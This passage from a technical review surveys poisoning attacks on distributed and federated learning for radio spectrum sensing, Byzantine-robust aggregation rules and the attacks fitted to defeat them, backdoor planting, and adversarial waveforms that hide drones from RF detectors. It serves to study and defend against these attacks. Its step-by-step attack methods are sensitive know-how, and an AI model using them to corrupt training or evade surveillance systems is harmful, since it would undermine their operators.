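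With 455 samples in total, an error rate of 25 to 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The large gaps under alfa and alfa-tilt are therefore probably real, but gaps of about one point may be due to chance.

### Transmitters that mislead the network while it learns

In an earlier experiment in the thesis, malicious transmitters poison the training data just by behaving like civilians. The experiment uses the same simulator but a different kind of SVM, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else. Malicious transmitters make up 5% of the training set. If they imitate civilian traffic during training, the model comes to classify their behavior as normal, and they can later avoid detection without a perfect imitation.

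Weerasinghe's defence compresses the 111 features into fewer dimensions. The direction of the compression is partly random, so the attacker cannot predict which changes will survive it. He models this as a game in which the transmitters choose how much to change their behaviour and the defender chooses how far to compress. At the equilibrium, the transmitters make a moderate change and the defender keeps 40% of the dimensions. The defender's payoff is then 0.935, compared with 0.901 against the same attack without compression. The gain is modest, but even a partial defence has some value because this kind of attack needs no access to the network.

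### What distribution saved and what it cost

Weerasinghe and colleagues compared their distributed SVM with a centralised one under the alfa attack. In the centralised version, the five nodes send all their examples to the fusion centre, which trains one model and returns its support vectors to each node. The distributed version exchanged 44.4% fewer data points on average, but its accuracy was 3.07% lower. They conclude that distribution is the better option for an SDR network.

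The saving is measured in data points and excludes the multipliers that must be sent with them. Nodes exchange support vectors after every round, so training that took more rounds would reduce or eliminate the saving. The amount of data is also small, since all 364 training samples total about 57 kilobytes at four bytes per feature. Few operators would give up 3% of their accuracy to save a fraction of that, although the trade could be worthwhile in a network with thousands of nodes and constant retraining.

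Part of the lost accuracy comes from the defence itself. LID estimates are unstable when there are few examples to compare, and each of the five nodes had only about 73, fewer than the study's usual batch of 100 for estimating K-LID. A larger network would not necessarily fix this, because the stability of the estimates depends on how many examples each node has.

### One captured node

Weerasinghe and colleagues warn that an attack can spread through the whole network even if only one node is compromised, but their experiment does not test this. They poisoned the pooled data before distributing the samples at random, so all five nodes probably received some false ones. They describe this as the worst case for the learning system, which it may be for some defences.

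A single captured node is less dangerous in some ways. It holds only a fifth of the samples, so an attacker who controls it cannot flip 30% of the labels or choose the most damaging ones from the entire training set.

But the captured node may be harder for this defence to catch. If it flips all its labels, its examples still form two tidy groups with the names swapped, so K-LID values calculated on that node alone look normal. An attacker who controls the node's software can also skip the defence and send invented support vectors at full weight. The cap on multipliers limits each vector's influence, but the attacker can send many vectors unless the fusion centre restricts the number.

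Assigning the samples to nodes at random also made the nodes' data similar. Real nodes have more varied data, and an unusual example may be the only trace of a transmitter that no other node can detect. A defence that gives less weight to unusual examples could cause the network to miss that transmitter.

A convincing field test would therefore need nodes in different locations, an attacker confined to some of them, and a defender who has not seen the attack beforehand. The simulator labels the malicious transmitters, but in the field an operator would have to identify them before training could start. The code and simulated data are public, so other researchers could at least test the case of one captured node without building a network.

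### Zhang and Zhu's networks without a fusion centre

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, do confine the attack to particular nodes. Their network has no fusion centre, and nodes send their neighbours model parameters instead of support vectors. Each node v trains its own boundary (wᵥ, bᵥ), and together the V nodes minimise

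½ Σ ‖wᵥ‖² + VC Σ max[0, 1 − yᵥₙ(wᵥ·xᵥₙ + bᵥ)],

where the first sum runs over nodes and the second over every example n at every node. Neighbouring nodes must also end up with the same w and b. In each round, a node compares its parameters with its neighbours' and keeps a running total of the differences, which pushes it towards agreement in the next round. This pressure to agree also gives a false boundary a way to spread, since honest nodes have to compromise with it.

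The attacker controls some of the nodes and alters their training examples. The total change at each node is limited, and the attacker is penalized for every number it alters. The learner tries to minimize the expression above and the attacker tries to maximize it, so Zhang and Zhu treat training as a game and look for its Nash equilibrium. As in the Melbourne study, the attacker knows the data and the algorithm, but here it also knows the layout of the network.

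In the numerical experiments, networks were more secure when they had fewer nodes, more neighbours per node, and the same number of neighbours for every node. Within a given network, however, nodes with fewer neighbours were safer. A plausible reason is that each link exposes a node to another source of false results, while a densely connected network spreads honest results faster. More training examples also made a node safer, but training took longer and used more memory. The number of neighbours may be hard to control with cheap radios, because range and terrain largely determine which ones can communicate.

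Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, extended the work to flipped labels and to attacks on the links between nodes, using a dataset of spam and ordinary email. Adding a little noise to the messages between neighbours was enough to disrupt training. They consider attacks during operation much weaker, because honest nodes still classify correctly and errors reveal which nodes are compromised. That holds when several nodes classify the same input. In surveillance, a transmitter may be within range of only one node, and if that node is compromised, no other node can check its output.

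These results support the claim, untested in the SDR experiment, that a few compromised nodes can damage the models of honest ones. But the evidence comes from email data and straight decision boundaries, while the SDR study used curved ones. According to Weerasinghe and colleagues, Zhang and Zhu's defence makes a node reject any update that would change its model too sharply, but it cannot handle the kernel that the SDR study uses to produce curved boundaries. The defence also assumes that the first batch of data is clean. If the attacker is present from the start, the node judges updates against a poisoned model and may reject the honest ones.

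## Which ways of combining updates limit the damage?

A server can use the median, or another rule that ignores extreme updates, instead of the mean to stop a single compromised node from rewriting the shared model. These rules work much less well against several nodes that coordinate and keep their updates close to honest ones. In some experiments with about 20% of the nodes compromised, the rules did worse than the mean. Their protection depends heavily on how similar the honest nodes' updates are and how many nodes take part in each round. A small set of trusted data at the fusion centre can help even when most updates are false.

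### Why fixed weights fail

A server might keep the mean but give some nodes more weight than others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule of this kind tolerates even one compromised node. Suppose the server adds up the updates V₁ to Vₙ with any fixed, non-zero weights λ₁ to λₙ. An attacker who controls node n and wants the result to be U sends

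Vₙ = (U − Σ λᵢVᵢ)/λₙ, summed over the other nodes.

If the server halves a malicious node's weight in the average, the attacker can compensate by doubling the update that node sends. The attacker must know the other nodes' updates to move the average to an exact target, but a rough guess will get close. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which node is malicious.

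### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values the nodes sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if there is an even number of values.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server sorts the values, removes the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the rest. The value of β should be at least the expected number of compromised nodes.

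Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n nodes are compromised, then proceeds as follows:

1. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

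Suppose six honest nodes send 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 for one parameter, with a mean of 10, and a seventh node sends −100. The median of all seven is 9. With β = 1, the trimmed mean drops −100 and 15 and averages the rest, which also gives 9. Krum with f = 1 scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of 9 are 8, 10, 6 and 12, so its score is 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20. Krum adopts 9, since 8 and 10 each score 25, the other honest updates score higher, and −100 scores nearly 47,000. The table also shows the results for three false updates, with β and f both set to 3.

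| False updates added to the six honest ones | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of −100 | −5.7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three of −100 | −26.7 | 8 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Three of 6 | 8.7 | 8 | 7.7 | 6 |

Against crude attacks, all three rules stay close to the honest mean of 10. In the last row, the attackers copy the lowest honest value, and the plain mean does best. Krum does worst because the false updates are close to one another, which gives them the lowest score.

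Krum scores each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbours, because two attackers can easily defeat a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. With eight updates, for example, one attacker can send −1,000, which drags the mean far from the honest values, and the other can send exactly that mean, −134.3. The mean of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks −134.3. Krum ignores distant updates, so the −1,000 cannot improve the score of −134.3.

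Each rule tolerates only a limited number of compromised nodes. The median and the trimmed mean require that fewer than half the nodes are compromised, and Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n nodes are compromised. Krum can also select an update that is close to its neighbours overall but has one wildly wrong parameter. To prevent this, a later rule, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to them. Its guarantee allows at most slightly less than a quarter of the nodes to be compromised.

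Krum's guarantee also assumes that honest updates are independent samples from the same distribution and that they vary little. With 100 nodes and f = 20, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 36 times as long as the typical error in one honest update. Nodes can reduce their errors by training on larger batches, but the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best settings, so the condition is likely to fail late in training.

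### Small shifts in the same direction

The designers of these rules expected attackers to send updates far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can do better with small changes. Their attack, with m of n nodes compromised, works like this:

1. The compromised nodes train honestly and compare their results. From these they estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across the network.
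2. They calculate how many honest nodes they need on their side to form a majority, s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m.
3. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, they find the largest z for which about s honest nodes probably lie beyond μ + zσ.
4. They all send μ + zσ, which is then likely to be the median.

If 24 of 50 nodes are compromised, s is 2. About 96% of honest values must then lie below the false one, which gives z = 1.75. The attackers do not need to see any honest node's update.

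In the experiments, 51 nodes trained a model to classify small colour photographs, and a fifth of them shifted every parameter in their updates by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model was right 59.6% of the time. Under attack, it lost 66% of that accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with the plain mean. With Krum, accuracy fell to about 20%, almost the same as when all 51 nodes shifted their updates, so Krum must have selected the attackers' update in most rounds.

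A shift this small does so much harm because the honest nodes' updates differ from one another by more than the model needs to move. Suppose honest updates to a parameter average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If 24% of the nodes shift theirs by −1.5, the mean falls by 0.36 to −0.26, and the parameter moves the wrong way. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, inner product manipulation, that works for the same reason. Most robust rules guarantee a result close to the honest mean, but not one that points in the same direction.

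The experiment does not justify going back to the plain mean. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker can use one node to send a huge update, in case the server uses the mean, and the rest to send the small shifts. The photographs were also a hard task for a small model, which makes honest nodes' updates vary more. On handwritten digits, serious damage required larger shifts.

The same method can plant a backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, attackers controlled 24% of the nodes and kept their shifts within 0.2 standard deviations. A bright square in the corner of an image then triggered the false answer almost every time, whether the server used Krum, Bulyan or the trimmed mean, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With the plain mean, the backdoor worked only 37% of the time, but a stronger version reached 100%.

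### Attacks fitted to the rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed attacks tailored to particular rules for combining updates. For each parameter, the attacker estimates whether training without an attack would raise or lower it, then pushes it the other way.

Compromised nodes attack the median and the trimmed mean by sending values just outside the honest range. The trimmed mean may discard all of these values, but it then also discards honest values at the other end, as in the second row of the table above. To attack Krum, one compromised node sends an update that moves the model as far in the wrong direction as it can while still getting the lowest score. The others send near copies of that update so that it has close neighbours.

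The next table gives the percentage of images that the shared model misclassified when 20 of 100 nodes were compromised. The attackers knew the aggregation rule but had only their own nodes' data and models.

| Images and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Krum | 16% | 16% | 90% |
| Clothing, trimmed mean | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| Clothing, median | 9% | 12% | 21% |
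| Tissue samples, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Tissue samples, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Tissue samples, median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

There are ten kinds of clothing, so a model with a 90% error rate is no better than guessing. Krum again did worst, probably because it uses one node's whole update, while the other two rules combine values from many nodes. The fitted attack had less effect on a small medical dataset, but it still raised the error from 2–3% to 14–17%. That dataset has 455 training examples and 30 features, about the size of the SDR experiment's data.

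Fitted attacks began to work when 10–15% of the nodes were compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues found robust rules effective when 1% were compromised, so the two results do not conflict. In a network of 20 sensors, an attacker reaches 10% by capturing two.

Keeping the rule secret helps only a little. On handwritten digits, the trimmed mean's error rose from 12% to 15% under an attack designed for Krum, and to 23% under one designed for the trimmed mean. But the second attack worked just as well against the median. The server could instead trim more values, which weakens the attack but loses some accuracy when nobody is attacking. Returning to an earlier model when training goes wrong would not work, because the training error kept falling during the attack.

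### Honest nodes in unusual places

Like K-LID weighting, a robust rule may suppress the only evidence of a transmitter that just one node detects. Suppose the node sending 15 in the earlier example is in a valley with such a transmitter and sends 40 instead. With either value, the median of the six honest updates is 9.5, the trimmed mean discards that node's update, and Krum selects a different one.

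*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that existing rules can fail to settle on a good model when nodes have different data, even if every node is honest. Heterogeneous data also make attacks easier, because false updates are harder to distinguish when honest ones vary widely. As Fang and colleagues made the nodes' data less similar, the error rates of the median and the trimmed mean rose, with and without an attack.

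Sensors can produce different data even when they run the same software. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, recorded how four Electrosense sensors used their processors, memory and files, so that a model could learn to recognise infected ones. Sensors built on the Raspberry Pi 4 gave similar readings, but the one built on the older Raspberry Pi 3 had a different range for most measurements. An honest node could therefore look suspicious just because its hardware is older. The researchers also note that one sensor's data can stand in for several participants of the same type. This is convenient, but it makes honest nodes more alike than they would be in the field, which favours robust aggregation rules in experiments.

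One remedy is to make updates more similar before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, the server randomly splits the updates into small groups and averages each group. The averages vary less than the individual updates, but a single compromised node can corrupt its group's average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of s nodes can multiply the compromised share by s. With α = 0.3 and groups of two, up to 60% of the averages could be false, giving the attacker a majority.

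The same paper recommends nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. Unlike bucketing, this method does not depend on how the updates are randomly grouped, and in the paper's experiments it estimated the mean of the honest updates more accurately and consistently.

Even with mixing, the server cannot recognise every false update. In the mimic attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe, all the compromised nodes copy one honest node's update. Every update the server receives could therefore have come from an honest node, but the copied node has far too much influence. If the attacker copies a node in a valley with little radio traffic, the model may become poor at recognising signals that nodes elsewhere receive every day.

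### A limit that applies to every rule

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much error heterogeneous data make unavoidable. They describe the differences between honest nodes with two numbers, G and B. Let gᵢ be honest node i's gradient and g the mean of the honest gradients. Then, for every possible model,

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

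G measures how much the honest nodes can disagree at the best shared model, where their average gradient is zero. B measures how quickly that disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. Setting B to zero assumes that the disagreement never exceeds a fixed limit. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption is unrealistic even for fitting a straight line.

Their theorem says that no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless α < 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the guaranteed error ε cannot be smaller than

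ε ≥ (G²/8μ) · α/[1 − (2 + B²)α].

Here ε is how far the model's average loss on the honest nodes' data exceeds the lowest possible value, and μ measures the curvature of the loss. The unavoidable error grows with the compromised share α and with the honest nodes' disagreement, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1/(2 + B²). The next table gives the factor that multiplies G²/8μ.

| Compromised share α | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
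|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 3.0 | No limit |

An attacker must control half the network to make the error unlimited when B = 0, a third when B = 1, and a sixth when B = 2.

Allouah and colleagues prove this with a network in which f nodes pull the model strongly towards one answer, another f pull it equally strongly towards a different one, and the rest pull only weakly. Either strong group could be the attackers. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any model it chooses will be wrong for the honest nodes in at least one case.

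The bound assumes that the server has no information except the updates, and its proof covers a class of loss functions with a single lowest point, which excludes most neural networks. Under those assumptions, Allouah and colleagues show that the error of a robust form of gradient descent matches the bound up to a constant factor, so another rule could not do much better. In their experiments, they combined this method with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean.

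An operator can reduce G and B by training separate models for nodes in similar surroundings. But each model then learns from fewer nodes, so an attacker needs to capture fewer of them to exceed the limit.

### When the draw favours the attacker

The limits on α apply to the nodes that take part in a given round. In the simulations by Pham and colleagues, with 30 of 100 nodes compromised and ten drawn per round, the chance of drawing exactly j compromised nodes is

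P(j) = C(30, j) · C(70, 10 − j)/C(100, 10).

Adding this up for j = 6 to 10 gives 3.9%, so compromised nodes should form a strict majority in about four of 100 rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰⁰, or about 98%.

Most of the rules lose their guarantees well before the attacker controls a strict majority of the updates. If five of ten updates are false, the middle two values may be one honest and one false, and the attacker can make their mean, which is the median, as large as it likes.

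| Rule, with ten nodes per round | Compromised nodes needed to void its guarantee | Rounds in which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | 5 | 14% |
| Krum | 4 | 35% |
| Bulyan | 2 | 86% |

An attacker who controls the result of the rule in a single round can replace the whole model. The simplest remedy is to draw more nodes. If the server drew 30 of the 100 each round, compromised nodes would make up half or more of those drawn in fewer than 1% of rounds, and if all 100 took part, they never would. Drawing more nodes uses more radio traffic and battery power, but a small sensor network can probably handle this, especially with the compact models that Pham and colleagues use.

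### Checking updates against trusted data

A fusion centre that has some verified data can use it to test updates, rather than counting how many agree. Fang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the server measures how each update affects the model's loss on the server's test data, then removes those that increase it most before applying a robust rule. This worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not against those designed for Krum.

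Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong later developed FLTrust, in which the server trains its own update on a small trusted dataset. The server then gives more weight to nodes' updates the more closely their direction matches that of its own. Pham and colleagues tested FLTrust on spectrum sensing and found that it kept working in rounds when most updates were malicious. But it still gave some weight to malicious updates, particularly late in training, and it learned more slowly than their own defence.

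That defence, SSVax, takes its idea from vaccination. The fusion centre attacks a copy of its own model to learn what malicious updates look like:

1. It keeps 200 correctly labelled recordings.
2. In each round, it changes the labels in the way it expects an attacker to, and trains the current model on the result. This produces a simulated malicious update, or "vaccine". It can prepare several vaccines for different attacks.
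3. It sorts the nodes' updates into groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each update to the nearest of several centres. Each vaccine is a fixed centre. One further centre starts at the mean of the updates and moves to the mean of its own group after each pass.
4. When the groups stop changing, it discards every update grouped with a vaccine and averages the rest.
5. It trains the averaged model briefly on the 200 correctly labelled recordings.

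Pham and colleagues tested SSVax on simulated mobile-phone signals across 16 channels and on their real SDR recordings of four channels. On the simulated signals, SSVax detected every malicious update when 30% of the nodes flipped all their labels. On the real recordings, it detected every malicious update even when 70% of the nodes labelled every channel the same way. It discarded no honest updates in either test.

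Attacks on only a few channels were harder to detect because the malicious node still did most of its training honestly. The table gives the percentage of malicious updates that SSVax missed on the simulated signals.

| Channels attacked | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 of 16 | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 of 16 | 2% | 14% | 24% |
| 2 of 16 | 89% | 77% | 45% |
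| 1 of 16 | 99% | 99% | 43% |

The number of channels mattered much more than the compromised share. A larger α did not consistently make detection harder, and it made detection easier when four channels were under attack.

Pham and colleagues improved the results by grouping updates based on how accurate each node's model was on each channel, instead of on the model's parameters. With two channels under attack, this version caught every malicious update once the model had settled, after about 50 of 100 rounds. Some got through before that, so an attacker who acts early could still affect training. The fusion centre also has to test every node's model in every round.

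SSVax requires the defender to guess the type of attack. The guess does not have to be exact, since vaccines made by flipping labels also caught nodes that assigned labels at random. But Pham and colleagues warn that the defence may perform differently if the real and simulated attacks target different channels. They tested it only against false labels, not against forged updates.

A forged update could defeat the grouping as described. Suppose nine honest nodes send +1, the vaccine is −1 and an attacker sends −1,000. The movable centre starts at the mean of these ten updates, −99.1. The honest updates are closer to the vaccine, so the fusion centre groups them with it and discards them. The attacker's update is closer to the movable centre and is the only one left to average. The fusion centre could prevent this by limiting the size of each update before grouping.

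Trusted data are easier to get in spectrum sharing, where licence holders can confirm when they were transmitting, than in surveillance, where the people being watched will not provide labels. An operator could use its own test transmitters, but the recordings would have to represent conditions across the whole network. Pham and colleagues also divided the data evenly in their tests, which kept honest updates close together. In the field, an update from an honest node with unusual surroundings might be closer to a vaccine.

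### Which rules stand up to attackers who adapt?

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing, which makes published results hard to compare. To address this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a common test system with 15 attacks and 17 defences. They conclude that Krum and the median work against simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed updates, but that later attacks imitate the statistics of honest updates and are much harder to detect.

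Testing against a fixed attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such tests, includes versions of Baruch and colleagues' attack and of inner product manipulation that adjust the size of the false shift. It also lets researchers combine a robust rule with nearest-neighbour mixing, with bucketing, or with clipping, which shortens any update that is too long.

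A comparison in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters. With 40% of the participants malicious, a model trained on handwritten digits using the plain mean was right 92.9% of the time. The geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, reached about 88%. FoolsGold, a defence against Sybil attacks that gives less weight to nodes with very similar updates, reached about 94%. A single node can move the plain mean anywhere, so the attack tested must have been weak, and the ranking is little guide to how these methods would perform against attackers who adapt. The paper leaves out Krum because one wrong choice could reduce accuracy to almost zero.

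None of these rules reliably withstands an adaptive attacker who controls a fifth of the nodes. Of the simple ones, the median and the trimmed mean have held up best, and Krum used alone is a poor choice. Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean has the strongest theoretical support when nodes have different data. SSVax performed best on radio data, but it has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

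## Can a transmitted signal alone fool the whole network?

Majority votes and robust aggregation rules rely on honest nodes outnumbering false ones. A transmitter can defeat them without compromising any node, because every honest node in range receives the same transmission and reports it accurately. This works well against simple detectors. Fooling a trained classifier at several nodes at once is harder because each node receives a slightly different version of the signal, but an attacker who owns the transmitter under surveillance avoids much of that difficulty.

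### Imitating the licence holder

In spectrum sharing, the licence holder is called the channel's primary user. An attacker who imitates the primary user's signal while the channel is idle can make the other users leave it. Engineers call this primary user emulation, and Kallas groups it with jamming as an attack on what the nodes observe.

Combining reports from more nodes makes the attack more reliable. Energy detectors cannot distinguish a real transmission from an equally strong imitation. If each node detects a transmission with probability 0.8, a five-node majority vote detects 94% of real transmissions and also accepts 94% of imitations. With better nodes that detect each transmission with probability 0.95, both figures rise to 99.9%.

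Nodes can also check a signal's format, but an attacker can record a genuine broadcast and replay it. A secret key is much harder to imitate. *Seeing is Believing* (Hussain, Gundapu and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built from cheap SDRs, in which a client sends a 1 as energy and a 0 as silence. An attacker who transmits during the silences makes half the bits unreadable. To prevent this, the client spreads each 1 over 20 bursts and uses a secret key to choose each burst's strength from eight levels. An attacker without the key has about one chance in 10¹⁸ of guessing the sequence. The base station divides each burst by its expected strength and plots the results, and a neural network learns to distinguish the compact cluster of genuine bursts from the scatter of forged ones.

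A method that uses a shared key only works when the transmitter cooperates. A surveillance target will not share a key with the people watching it, so they have to rely on classifiers, which an attacker can mislead in other ways.

### Changing a classifier's answer

Evasion adds a small waveform to a signal so that a trained model misclassifies it. (A radio-triggered backdoor, like the one in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, requires the attacker to corrupt the model's training first.) If the transmitter sends x, node i receives

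yᵢ = hᵢx + wᵢ,

where wᵢ is noise and hᵢ is the node's channel, meaning the way the path weakens the signal and shifts its phase. When an attacker sends a waveform δ from somewhere else, the node receives

yᵢ = hᵢx + gᵢδ + wᵢ,

where gᵢ is the channel from the attacker to that node.

To design δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, instead of the parameters as in training. This gradient gives the small change to the input that would most increase the loss. A simplified classifier shows why such a change can be so weak. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 256 input numbers by +1 or −1 and adds the results. Random noise of size ε in each input typically changes the total by 16ε, because most of it cancels. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to its multiplier shifts the total by 256ε, so noise would need 256 times as much power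 to have the same effect.

Wong and colleagues cite two early studies in which a waveform with a tenth of the signal's power (10 dB below it) completely defeated a neural network that identified modulation types. In another early study, waveforms designed using a neural network also misled support vector machines and decision trees. But most early experiments, and some recent ones, added the waveform in software, so it never had to travel through the air. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), for example, adds it directly at the receiver's antennas, and cautions that the results show a weakness in the model but do not establish that the attack would work over the air.

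In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of ten real low-power LoRa radios. Their model identified the radios by hardware flaws and was right 97.6% of the time. Adversarial waveforms with a thousandth of the signal's power (−30 dB) cut its accuracy to 5.2%, but the researchers added these waveforms in software.

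That attack needs a separate waveform for every packet, which is impractical in real time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a universal waveform that the attacker can prepare once and reuse. At −30 dB it made one type of model misidentify 88.2% of packets, even though the attacker had neither the model nor its training data. Impersonating a chosen device took much more power. Even with a separate waveform for each packet and full knowledge of the model, the attacker needed to transmit at −5 dB, about a third of the signal's power, to make the model attribute 98.9% of packets to that device.

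The most realistic test is in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, where Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked models that detect drone transmissions in spectrograms, which are images of a signal's energy by time and frequency. They computed one short waveform and transmitted it in a loop alongside the drone's signal, at about a tenth of that signal's power. They applied random time shifts while designing the waveform, so they did not have to synchronise it with the drone's signal. They prepared it on substitute models with the same five designs as the real detectors but different training data. The ranges in the table cover the five detectors.

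| Distance to antenna | Target drone missed, no attack | Target drone missed, attack | Other drones missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 3.3–18.3% |

The attack hid one drone and left most of the others visible, so an operator would have little reason to suspect a fault. In software tests, ordinary noise of the same power had almost no effect.

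The experiment used idle drones and one receiving antenna in an office, and the researchers adjusted the transmitter so the waveform arrived at the intended strength. The table covers only one drone model, and in software tests on another, two of the five detectors still scored at least 0.90 out of 1 under attack. The results show that evasion can work over the air at short range, but they are weak evidence that it would work against a network of nodes in different places.

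### Why a second receiver is harder to fool

At 2.45 GHz, the centre of the band in the drone experiment, a radio wave is about 12 cm long, so a path that is 6 cm longer reverses its phase. If the waveform reaches a node at an angle θ from the phase the attacker planned, the part that helps the attack is cos θ times its full size. At 90° the waveform contributes nothing, and at 180° it strengthens the correct answer. When the angles vary randomly over the length of the waveform, their effects cancel and the waveform acts like ordinary noise.

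In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated transmitted attacks on a model that distinguishes 11 kinds of modulation. A weak waveform designed without regard to the channel left accuracy close to normal. One fitted to a single receiver's channel fooled that receiver but had no effect on a second.

They then designed one waveform to fool both receivers. For each possible wrong answer, they calculated the change to the signal that would push each receiver towards it, corrected for that receiver's channel, and added the changes together. They kept the wrong answer that fooled the most receivers. A single transmission could fool both, provided the attacker knew both models, both received signals and both channels.

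That is a lot for an attacker to know about a surveillance network. Two radios that exchange signals can estimate the path between them from each other's transmissions, but a node that only listens on a frequency transmits nothing there for the attacker to measure. The attacker also has to divide the same limited power among more nodes as the network grows. However, the simulation may exaggerate the difference between receivers, because it applies a separate fading value to each of the 128 samples in a signal, and a real channel usually changes little in so short a time.

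In another simulation, *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) found that a single attacker succeeded much more often with more antennas, because it could send the waveform over whichever path was strongest at the moment. Several independent attackers with one antenna each did no better than one attacker with several antennas and the same total power.

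### When the target shapes its own signal

The problem of different channels largely disappears if the attacker adds the waveform at the transmitter itself. Each node then receives

yᵢ = hᵢ(x + δ) + wᵢ.

The channel still distorts the combined signal, but both parts take the same path, so their relative power and phase stay the same at every node. A separate transmitter on the ground cannot keep them the same. If it is 100 m from one node and 1 km from another, the second node receives about a hundredth of the power that the first does. A drone operator who wants to hide from a whole network would therefore do better to put the extra transmitter on the drone.

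In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), a transmitter alters its own symbols so that an eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation while the intended receiver can still decode the message. On an SDR testbed, an attack in *Hacking the Waveform* (2020) succeeded up to 97% of the time against a classifier that distinguishes five devices. In *Securing Physical Layer Passband Signals Via Machine Learning* (2021), McClintick connected two SDRs by cable and found that strong attacks reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. Training the classifier on attacked signals helped it resist moderate attacks. The cable had none of the reflections that make nodes receive different versions of the same signal, so the experiment did not test whether one attack could fool them all.

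Reflections can still spoil a signal that was convincing when transmitted. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested attack models that imitate another device's hardware flaws. The models trained on channels with reflections mostly kept working in other channels, but the one trained only on a channel with noise and no reflections did not. In two of the simulated environments, the attacks succeeded far less often when reflections were strong relative to the direct path.

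Unless the signal is a decoy that carries no message, the attacker also has to keep its own link working. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) found a trade-off between maintaining the data rate and disguising people's movements from a classifier that reads them from Wi-Fi signals. On one dataset, its method needed more power than two rival attacks to reduce the classifier to random guessing, so the estimated data rate was lower.

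### When every node runs the same model

In federated learning, a waveform that fools one node's copy of the shared model is likely to fool the others, unless differences between their channels prevent it. Using different models can help, but how much depends on the voting rule. The table considers five nodes trying to detect an active transmitter. It assumes that copies of the same model always fail together and that different models fail independently.

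| Chance of fooling one node | Network fooled, same model | Different models, majority vote | Different models, one report is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% |

If the network decides by majority vote, using different models helps only when the waveform fools each of them less than half the time. If the waveform fools them more often than that, using different models makes the network slightly easier to fool. Different models help much more in a network that raises the alarm on a single report, but such a network also raises many more false alarms.

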